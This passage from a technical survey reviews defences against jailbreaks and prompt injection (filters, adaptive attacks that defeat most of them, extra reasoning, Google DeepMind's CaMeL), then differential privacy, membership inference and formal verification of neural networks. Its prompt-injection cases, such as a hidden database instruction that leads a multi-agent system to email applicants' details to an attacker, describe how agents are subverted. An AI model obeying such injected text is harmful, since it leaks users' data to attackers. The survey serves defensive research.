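The perplexity filter failed because it averages over the whole prompt. Suppose 20 gibberish tokens each have a probability of one in 10,000, and every other token has a probability of one in ten. With 20 ordinary tokens the perplexity is about 316, but with 480 it is about 13. Jain and colleagues' stricter filter checks short stretches separately, so it should be harder to fool by adding ordinary text.

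The training on attack strings reused the same ten strings throughout, so it was weaker than the adversarial training used for images. It still made attacks harder. For one of the other models, the length of a successful string rose from 100 tokens to 300, and the number of steps needed to find it rose from 500 to 2,300.

Blocking any reply that contains "purple" solves the problem completely. Kim and colleagues found that filtering replies also solves some real benchmarks. In a test of toxic replies, blocking everything the benchmark's own scoring tool flagged brought measured toxicity to zero for all five models, without affecting their answers to harmless reading questions. But when they used the classifier from another benchmark as a filter, it rejected 64.3% of a model's answers to such questions, because a filter also enforces any mistakes in its definition of what to block.

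### Attackers who adapt

Most later defences had similar weaknesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Some added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model against known attacks, some added a separate filter, and some relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack such as GCG.

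The researchers chose an attack suited to each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For two defences that add instructions to the prompt, the attack success rate rose from about 1% under a fixed set of attacks to over 95%. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters let through 71% of attacks. Each defence had its own tests, so these figures don't show which defence is best.

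Jain and colleagues were right that text optimizers were weak, and Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable. But attackers succeeded with other methods, including searches guided by a language model, models trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and human attacks from a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants collectively broke every defence.

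With images, a short program such as PGD finds attacks better than any person, so researchers can run a standard test like AutoAttack. Nasr and colleagues think testing a language model is closer to ordinary computer security, where experts design an attack for each target. For both images and language models, training against a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones.

Nasr and colleagues also refuse to assume that an attacker has limited computing power, unless breaking the defence would take more computation than anyone could carry out. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can overcome in a day is not secure. This is the right standard if one successful attack would do serious damage. A company that mainly wants fewer offensive replies may still gain from making attacks require more computation, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful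 against unsophisticated attackers.

### Whether the field is making progress

Rando and colleagues argue that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones, and that another decade of work may produce little. Their examples include jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoned training data and membership inference (working out whether a particular text was in the training data).

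The definition of unlearning has become vague. It used to mean removing the influence of one training record, and the ideal result was a model trained without that record. Developers now want to remove whole topics, such as knowledge of biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and nobody can say exactly where the boundary lies. Some researchers also assume a stronger attacker and try to build language models that stay safe even if the attacker retrains them, whereas an attacker who could retrain an image classifier would trivially win.

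Without an exact goal or a limited set of changes, a certificate has nothing to cover, and adversarial training has no clear worst case to search for. Companies also update their models without saying so, which makes evaluations hard to repeat. Schwinn and colleagues add that a useful check from image research doesn't work for language models. An attacker with no limits can replace the whole image, so if that attack fails, the test is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so their failure doesn't reveal a faulty test.

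Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views, one of which is that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones. This view has some merit, because real users carry out jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating an attack is worthwhile when the potential harm is clear, but they want scientific work to focus on small, exactly defined problems, such as the Purple Problem.

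Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. This is still difficult because the same knowledge can appear in many forms, and a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Some researchers try to detect harmful behaviour from the model's internal activity, but similar detectors for images eventually failed.

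Companies may also reduce the risk enough by combining several protections and keeping them secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but say it also prevents outsiders from testing the system properly. Finally, many people point out that newer models are harder to attack. The reply is that this is true of typical attacks, but the worst case has barely improved.

### More time to reason

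The best evidence for the optimists comes from models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how much reasoning two early OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, did. In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing hostile instructions. As reasoning increased, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero, although the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

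They also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview without telling them how much reasoning the model was using. A successful attack took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest setting, about 16 at each of the three middle settings, and 22.6 at the highest.

More reasoning did not clearly help the model resist an automated attacker that rephrased requests for dangerous or illegal information. The attacker kept finding versions that the model could answer without clearly breaking its rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules, which in Kim and colleagues' terms is a problem of definition. Reasoning seems to help a model apply a clear rule, but it can't make an ambiguous rule clear.

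The benefit of more reasoning also depends on what the attacker can see. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that more reasoning made smaller open models more robust, but found that it made models less robust if the attacker had access to the intermediate steps.

Image inputs remained a weak point. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that pictures altered to fool Google's Bard model also worked 46% of the time against a version of o1 that accepts images. The most reasoning tested reduced this only to 39%. The researchers suspected that a model has to interpret an attacked image reasonably well before reasoning about it can help.

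Researchers adversarially fine-tuned the image encoder of an open reasoning model that had gained little robustness from extra reasoning. Extra reasoning then helped considerably. In a separate test, they told models to ignore text in a picture while a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack altered the picture to make them obey it. For the most robust model, the attacker's loss after 300 steps was 21.1 with the instruction and 12.4 without it, so the instruction left the attack much further from succeeding. For a model with no adversarial training, the instruction didn't help and the attack succeeded. Adversarial training therefore carried over to the image part of these systems, where the attacker still changes pixels.

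### A guarantee outside the model

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL on the assumption that a language model can always be fooled, so the system limits the consequences. It is meant for agents, which use tools such as email on a user's behalf. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design, which builds on his earlier proposal to use two models.

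Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. A "privileged" model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. A "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the address, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

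If the email contains an instruction to forward all the user's messages, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. The attacker might still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address. But the software records that the address came from an untrusted email, so the policy can block the message or ask the user to approve it. This is information-flow control, which tracks where data comes from and restricts where it can go.

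CaMeL's guarantee holds for any text the attacker writes, so it does not depend on a norm or a list of known attacks. But it covers only actions, so the quarantined model can still produce a false summary. It also does not protect against jailbreaks, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted.

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injections while they carry out simulated tasks with email, calendars and similar tools. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the defence CaMeL stops nearly all of these injections, and agents using it complete tasks about as well as unprotected agents. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, partly because the model has to write whole programs.

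Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison worries that users who see too many approval requests will start saying yes to everything, a problem that CaMeL's designers acknowledge. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and that features such as Python's error handling make it hard to prove that no information leaks.

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted a simplified version of CaMeL's central idea to agents that type commands into a computer, checking each command against a policy based only on the user's request. This did not measurably improve security, though the result applies only to the simplified version. Meta-SecAlign was the only added defence that helped, and Nasr and colleagues had defeated it with an adaptive attack.

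The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. One agent reads the database, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents treat it as data, but the coordinator includes the instruction in its request to the third agent, which treats the whole request as trusted and emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

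Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The last two rates barely differ, so the worked example is better evidence of the problem than the average rates. The fix made the agents less useful, but only modestly for the strongest models.

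Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they normally decide each step from what they see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo. The protected agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

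An attacker still couldn't add steps to the plan, but CaMeL's data policies no longer worked. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but the effect of a click at a given position depends on what is on the screen. An attacker could use a fake button in an advertisement to steer the agent down a branch of the plan that suited the attacker. Foerster and colleagues tried using a second, different model to check the first model's reading of the screen, because image attacks tend to transfer poorly between very different models. But small changes to an advertisement's pixels could make the first model give an answer plausible enough to pass the second model's check.

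## Privacy: what one record means in tables, graphs and text

In the attacks discussed so far, the attacker tries to make a model give a wrong or harmful answer. An attacker can also use a model that works as intended to learn about the people whose data went into it. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed in 2006, limits what a published statistic or a trained model reveals, which encrypting the stored data can't do. Its theorems hold for any kind of data, but they may not protect a person, because the basic guarantee covers one record, and a record can be a person, a friendship or a thousand tokens of text.

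### The definition

Let A be a procedure that uses some randomness to turn a dataset into a published result, such as a count or a trained model. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbouring if they are identical except for one record, which only one of them contains. A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

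Suppose ε is 2, δ is zero, and only D contains Bob's record. Since e² is about 7.4, a result that has a 1% chance without Bob's record has at most a 7.4% chance with it. The inequality also applies with D and D′ swapped, so his record can't make any result more than 7.4 times less likely either. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε and δ were both zero, the result couldn't depend on the data.

An attacker who sees the result can therefore raise the odds that Bob's record was in the data by a factor of at most 7.4. An attacker who was 50% sure can become at most 88% sure, and one who was 1% sure can become at most about 7% sure.

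δ allows for a small chance that the first part of the bound fails. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

The usual way to satisfy the definition is to add noise. One person can change the number of flu patients in a table by at most one. To publish that number with ε = 2, a hospital can add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak). The noise hides any one patient but hardly affects a count in the thousands.

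### Ten records instead of one

A guarantee for one record implies a weaker guarantee for several. Suppose D₀ and D_k differ in k records. Removing these records one at a time gives a chain of datasets in which each is a neighbour of the next. With δ = 0, applying the inequality at every step gives

Pr[A(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) Pr[A(D_k) ∈ S]

Under group privacy, a procedure that guarantees ε for one record guarantees kε for k records. If ε is 2 and the same fact appears in ten records, the factor rises from e², about 7.4, to e²⁰, about 485 million. A result with a one-in-a-billion chance without those ten records could have a 49% chance with them. The true effect may be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a result that reveals the fact. To keep the factor at 7.4 for all ten records together, the hospital would need an ε of 0.2 and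 therefore ten times as much noise in its count.

A positive δ grows as well, because each step multiplies the δ from the later steps by e^ε. For ten records and ε = 2, the total δ is about 76 million times the original.

### Choosing the record

A record is easiest to define in a table with one row per person. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) doubt that differential privacy can fully protect people whose lives appear in text, but they accept that it is useful for structured data such as a list of patients and their diagnoses. But if a table has one row per hospital visit, a patient with ten visits has ten records, and the hospital has to treat them as a single record to give the patient the full guarantee.

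In a social network, the record can be one friendship or one person. Edge-level privacy treats two networks as neighbouring if they differ in one friendship, while node-level privacy lets them differ in one person and all of that person's friendships. With an edge-level ε of 0.1, the combined ε for all the friendships of someone with 150 friends is 15, which allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of about 3.3 million when those friendships are removed. An attacker might then learn little about any one friendship but a lot about whether the person is in the network.

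Node-level privacy avoids this but needs much more noise. In a network of 1,000 people, removing one friendship changes the total number of friendships by one, but removing one person can change it by as much as 999. Publishing the total with the same ε therefore takes 999 times as much noise, unless the publisher can limit how many friendships each person contributes.

Text has no obvious unit to treat as one record, and researchers have used single words, sentences, documents and everything one user wrote. Sentences suit the training software, but deleting one sentence rarely removes a secret. Brown and colleagues prefer user-level privacy, which treats all of a person's text as one record, but they show that it can also fail. In their example, Alice messages Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks her about custody of the children and later tells Charlie the news. Deleting everything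 Alice wrote leaves Bob's question and his message to Charlie, and even deleting her whole conversation with Bob leaves his conversation with Charlie.

Text can contain a secret about someone who wrote none of it. In a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron, an employee sent a colleague the social security number of the employee's wife. User-level privacy would cover the number if it appeared only in that employee's emails, but the wife had no say in whether those emails became training data.

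Hundreds of people can also write about the same secret. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for about a year before they published anything. If each journalist's messages were one record with an ε of 2, the ε for all their messages together would be at least 600, which gives no meaningful protection. Yet the investigation was as secret as one known to only two people. Removing duplicate texts would not solve this, because the journalists described the same facts in different words.

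Ideally, the record would be the secret itself, but someone would then have to find every passage that reveals it, including Bob's question about custody. Differential privacy is appealing partly because nobody has to judge which passages are sensitive. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public. This is a demanding standard, and they agree that users are better off with differentially private training than with the same training without it. User-level privacy also works well for data such as a search history, where a person's secrets are mostly in their own text.

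### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. The model has one billion parameters, and its training collection has 13 trillion tokens, mostly in English. One record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Two datasets are neighbouring if they are identical except that one has a blank in place of a single sequence.

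The training method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each sequence in a batch and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit. It then adds random noise to the total before updating the model. The limit restricts how much one sequence can change the model, and the noise hides most of that change. Large batches help because the same noise matters less when more sequences contribute to the total. VaultGemma's training took 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 sequences.

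To make these sequences, the software packs several short documents together and splits long ones. A report of 10,000 tokens takes up at least ten sequences, so the factor for the whole report is at least the e²⁰ calculated above. Google also sampled some documents more than once, and each copy counts as a separate record. The number of copies was below three for most sources but reached seven in the worst case. A short personal web page with seven copies, each inside one sequence, has a combined ε of 14, or a factor of about 1.2 million. If other websites repeat the same personal details, their sequences add to the total.

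The δ is also fairly large for so much data. Thirteen trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences. A procedure that published each sequence with probability δ would publish one or two on average and still satisfy the definition of differential privacy. DP-SGD doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, but the stated δ alone doesn't rule out such a failure.

Sinha and colleagues tested for memorised text by giving each model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested reproduced some passages exactly or almost exactly, and VaultGemma reproduced none. The test fits the guarantee well, since both concern short stretches of text, but it could not detect a fact that the model had learned from many differently worded pages.

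The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a newer Google model trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and give the average share of correct claims in text each model wrote.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
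|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Correct claims about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

The biggest relative loss is on trivia. This makes sense because a trivia answer may appear in only a few training sequences, and the method limits what the model learns from a few sequences. Some of the gap may instead come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older data and training recipe. Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma's overall usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier.

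### When one record reveals another

Alice's divorce is a case of correlated records, where one person's data reveal something about another's. In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011) used such cases to dispute the popular claims that differential privacy needs no assumptions about the data and that it protects people even from an attacker who knows every record but one. Their argument relies on a theorem that no method can provide both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data were generated.

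Differential privacy can protect each record and still reveal a fact that several records share. For example, Bob lives with nine relatives, and if one of them catches a contagious disease, they all do. A health agency publishes the number of infected people at their address with an ε of 2, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.7. The true number is either 0 or 10, so a published value of 9.6 leaves no real doubt that Bob is infected. The guarantee for Bob's own record still holds, but all ten records contain the same fact, so the household's infection can change the probability of a published value by a factor of up to e²⁰, compared with e² for a change to one record.

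Defenders of differential privacy reply that it was never meant to stop inferences that would be possible without a person's record. If Bob had kept his record out of the data, the true number would have been 0 or 9, and the attacker would have reached the same conclusion. Similarly, an insurer can learn something about every known smoker from a study showing that smoking causes cancer, whether or not that smoker took part. A method that prevented all such inferences would also prevent most useful research.

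In the comments on Princeton CITP's blog post *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, McSherry challenged the claim that differential privacy needs an assumption about the data to provide its guarantees. The claim came from the paper discussed in the post, which proposed a new privacy definition for dependent records. McSherry was right about the theorem, which holds for any two neighbouring datasets, however their records are related. Brown and colleagues also accept this, but point out that the theorem protects people only as much as withholding one user's data would.

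Kifer and Machanavajjhala argue that removing a person's record differs from that person never having taken part. If Bob introduces his friends to one another on a social network, deleting Bob and all his friendships leaves the friendships between those friends, which would not exist if he had never joined. Even node-level privacy may therefore fail to hide that he took part. In a survey with one independent answer per person, removing a record has much the same effect as the person never having taken part. The difference is largest in networks and conversations, where one person's participation affects other people's records.

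Facts that are already public cause a related problem. *Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints* explains that critics use this problem to dispute the claim that the guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's example is a table about which someone has already published exact statistics. For instance, a hospital might reveal exactly how the number of patients in each of 100 wards differs from the number in the first ward, then publish all 100 numbers with independent noise and an ε of 1, which gives each a standard deviation of about 1.4. Subtracting the known differences gives 100 estimates of the number of patients in the first ward. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so rounding it almost always gives the exact number, and adding the known differences then gives the numbers for all the other wards.

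The noisy release still satisfies differential privacy, but the guarantee covers only what this release adds to the earlier, exact one, which did not satisfy it. This distinction may not matter much to the patients, because the two releases together reveal the exact numbers.

Definitions that account for correlations can restore more protection, but they require someone to specify which correlations are plausible, and they can fail in surprising ways. Damien Desfontaines's thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, discusses a definition that counts a result as private if someone could produce a similar one without a given person's record. If every record has an exact copy, anyone with the other records could easily restore the missing one, so publishing the entire database would count as private.

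### Finding out who was in the data

A theorem can give an upper bound on how much a procedure leaks, while an attack gives a lower bound. The standard attack is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on the records of a cancer clinic's patients, learning that someone's record was included can reveal their diagnosis.

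Differential privacy limits this attack. The model outputs that lead the attacker to answer "yes" form one of the sets S in the definition, so the chance of a "yes" for a record that was in the data is at most e^ε times the chance if the record had been left out, plus δ. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly answers "yes" for 0.1% of non-members can identify at most about 0.74% of members.

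The simplest membership inference attack classifies a record as a member of the training set whenever the model's loss on it is low. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this attack on a CIFAR-10 image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, because some images are easy to classify whether or not the model was trained on them.

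Their own attack, LiRA (the Likelihood Ratio Attack), accounts for how easy each image is to classify. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on random subsets of similar data, so that half are trained on a given image and half are not. The attacker then rescales the models' confidence in the right answer so that the values roughly follow a bell curve, and fits one curve to each half. Suppose the rescaled confidence averages 6 for models trained on the image and 2 for the others, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's value is 5, that value is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under the first curve as under the second. For an easy image the two curves would nearly coincide, so high confidence would be only weak evidence that the image was in the training data.

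Carlini and colleagues also object to judging attacks by their average accuracy. An attack that identifies one person in 1,000 with certainty and guesses for everyone else is right 50.05% of the time. An attack that does very slightly better than guessing on everyone can have the same accuracy, but only the first does real harm. They therefore recommend reporting how many members an attack identifies while producing very few false positives.

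| Training data | Members found, 0.1% false positives | Members found, 0.001% false positives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 8.4% | 2.2% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 27.6% | 11.2% | 82.6% |
| WikiText-103 sentences | 1.4% | 0.09% | 65.6% |

The 8.4% for CIFAR-10 is 84 times the false-positive rate, so if δ is negligible, the training procedure for those models can't satisfy differential privacy with an ε below about 4.4. The third row is for a small language model trained for 20 passes over about half a million sentences. On average, the attack did about as well against this model as against the CIFAR-10 model, but it identified far fewer members with confidence.

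The results for images also depend on how researchers train the models. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) repeated the LiRA attack on three image datasets and a set of purchase records in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. Standard measures against overfitting, which is learning the training examples too closely, made the attack much less effective. Starting from a pretrained model weakened it further. Both practices can also make a model more accurate, so developers have good reason to use them anyway.

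Jebreel and colleagues also question the assumption that half the candidates are members. With the CIFAR-10 rates from the table, about 99% of the attacker's "yes" answers would be right if half the candidates were members, but only about 46% if one in 100 were. A real attacker would probably do worse, because they would have to set the threshold using their own shadow models and couldn't be sure of a 0.1% false-positive rate on the target. The records that LiRA flagged most confidently also varied a lot between training runs.

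### Near-chance results for language models

The same kind of attack seemed almost useless against large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used AUC to measure how well each attack told members from non-members, with 50% again meaning no better than guessing. No attack exceeded 60% on any kind of text except code from GitHub, where the best reached about 72%.

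Other researchers had reported AUCs of around 80%, but they had often taken their non-members from text that appeared after the model's training data ended, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer text. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect with Wikipedia. The best attack on the largest model had an AUC of 57.9% when members and non-members came from the same period. This rose to 79.6% when the members were from before March 2020 and the non-members from August 2023 or later. Duan and colleagues could not recreate the earlier experiments exactly, so they don't attribute the whole disagreement to dates.

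The newer articles also overlapped less with the training data, which contained about 14% of their seven-word sequences on average, compared with more than 30% for non-members from the original period. Choosing non-members with little overlap made other attacks look better too, raising the best AUC for GitHub code from 69.0% to 90.8% on the largest model. Rando and colleagues list this unclear distinction between members and non-members as one reason privacy is harder to test for language models than for classifiers.

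An attack can also miss text that reveals as much as a member does. When Duan and colleagues replaced a few words in training passages with others of similar meaning, the attacks usually classified the results as non-members. But someone looking for a company's product launch date could learn it from training data that said either "product launch in Q2" or "launching product in Q2". Membership inference and differential privacy both treat these as different records, so neither directly measures whether the launch date is safe.

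### Weak attacks or a different way of training

Duan and colleagues' five attacks needed much less computation than LiRA, which requires the attacker to train many similar models. Their near-chance results could therefore mean that language models leak little or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to one billion parameters. They used 128 shadow models for each attack and chose members and non-members at random from the same collection of web text, which rules out the problem with dates.

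LiRA clearly did better than guessing, so the earlier attacks had missed some of the leakage, but it was far from reliable. When each model was trained for one pass over an amount of text suited to its size, the AUC ranged from 54.7% to 69.9%. The AUC did not rise steadily with model size, and the model with one billion parameters had one of the lowest, at 55.3%.

Repeating the training data made membership inference much easier. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 62.0% after one pass through the whole dataset but 74.4% after two passes through half of it, with the same total amount of training. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 57.3% after the first pass to 79.7% after the tenth. Duan and colleagues had also found that more passes made membership inference easier. The CIFAR models that LiRA attacked so successfully had learned to classify all 25,000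 of their training images correctly, which is very different from training on billions of words once.

Low leakage therefore seems to be due mostly to how developers train large language models, and partly to weak attacks. The application domain may also matter, since ordinary sentences share phrases in a way that photographs do not. None of these experiments separated the effects of training and domain, which would require training an image model for a single pass over an enormous collection and attacking it in the same way. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model for ten passes over a few thousand patient letters shouldn't rely on the near-chance attack results for Pythia.

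Membership inference is only one kind of privacy leak. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be members, of which 713 were, and tested whether the model would reproduce them. Even the easiest passage to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no link between how easily an attacker could tell that a passage was in the training data and how easily the model would repeat it. The ordinary Gemma models did repeat some of their training text, so a developer has to test for both membership inference and extraction.

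## Formal verification: from aircraft control to images and malware

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification, an exact statement of what the system must do. The value of the proof depends on the specification, just as the value of a differential privacy theorem depends on what counts as one record. Engineers can specify good advice to an aircraft using distances and angles. They have found it much harder to write useful specifications for photographs and malware, although the same software can check all three kinds of specification.

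### Checking every case

Many neural networks consist mainly of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A unit is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed combination of on and off units, the network is a linear formula.

For a network with one input x, two units h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1), and the output y = h₁ − 2h₂, a verifier can prove that y never exceeds 1 by checking the four combinations of active and inactive units.

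| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x up to 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x from 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| on | on | x of 1 or more | 2 − x, so at most 1 |
| off | on | none | none |

The output is at most 1 in every case that can occur, so the proof covers all numbers x, which testing could not do. If the specification covered only inputs between 0.2 and 0.8, the first unit would always be on and the second always off, so the verifier would have only one case to check.

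With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program of the same name that avoids checking most of them in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, by letting a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input. It then repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into separate "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. Once the program had split about 10% of the units, this narrowing often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

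### Advice to aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had first stored the right advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks to replace it. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

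One property says that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead. It applies when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead and flying in almost the opposite direction, and both aircraft are fast. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applied in just under eight hours in total, or about 11 minutes per network.

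Properties that covered more situations took longer to check. One about distant, slow aircraft took about 110 hours to check for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. Another took 50 hours for a single network. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

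These proofs hold for every encounter in the stated ranges. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a fault in the untested ones.

### Photographs

Nobody can write down, in terms of pixel values, what makes a picture show a cat. The usual specification for an image classifier is therefore that the label stays constant near a chosen test picture, which is what a norm-bounded certificate guarantees. This covers far less than the aircraft properties do, because a new photograph normally lies outside the regions already checked and needs its own proof.

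Such proofs also require giving up some accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading CIFAR-10 network trained to make proofs easier. It classified 57.19% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and a verifier could certify 35.49% of the test pictures against changes of up to eight brightness steps. The RobustBench record for accuracy under attack at the same limit is 75.28%.

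Putting an image-generating network in front of the network being verified can make the specification more meaningful. One benchmark in the competition does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The inputs become the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings, so the specification can limit how far the steering may deviate from a simple formula based on position and heading. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it applies to a real runway only as far as the generator is realistic.

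### Malware classifiers

Some of the same tools can check malware classifiers, but the usual norm-bounded property is even less meaningful for programs than for images. In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried to find meaningful changes to the inputs. They trained three small networks, each 99% accurate, to tell malicious programs from harmless ones using 2,381 features.

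Robinette and colleagues then let each feature change by up to 0.1% of its range. For the simplest network, the verifiers certified 19 of 100 programs when all the features could change, and 96 when only continuous features and counts could change. The researchers held the other features fixed in the second case because a 0.1% change can be meaningless, as it is for a yes-or-no feature.

The second set of changes is part of the first, so every program certified against the first set is also certified against the second. The rise from 19 to 96 is therefore not evidence that meaningful changes are less dangerous.

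Some of the limits also make little sense for real files. In the paper's example, a feature that ranges from 3 to 567 may change by at most 0.56. If that feature is a count, such as the number of imported libraries, no other whole number is within the limit, so the proof covers no possible change to it. A feature with a range of 4.3 billion may change by up to 4.3 million. An attacker who adds a library would probably also change features that the second test holds fixed.

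Robinette and colleagues also verified networks that sort images of malware into 25 families. Depending on the network and the verifier, they could certify 62% to 82% of the images against changes of up to three brightness steps. They had shrunk each image to 64 by 64 pixels, so for a one-megabyte program each pixel represents about 256 bytes, and a small change to one pixel doesn't correspond to any particular edit to the program. All the images were of malware, so an error would put a program in the wrong family, not label it harmless.

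A specification based on edits to the file would be more useful. Chen and colleagues' proofs for PDFs came closer to this, because they covered any insertion, however large, into one part of the document tree.

Text has a similar problem. For a benchmark called safeNLP, researchers rewrote sentences without changing their meaning, turned each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the versions of a sentence. The property to verify is that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Some points in the box may match no sentence, so a counterexample may be impossible to write as text. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the property does not cover it.

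### The scale reached by 2026

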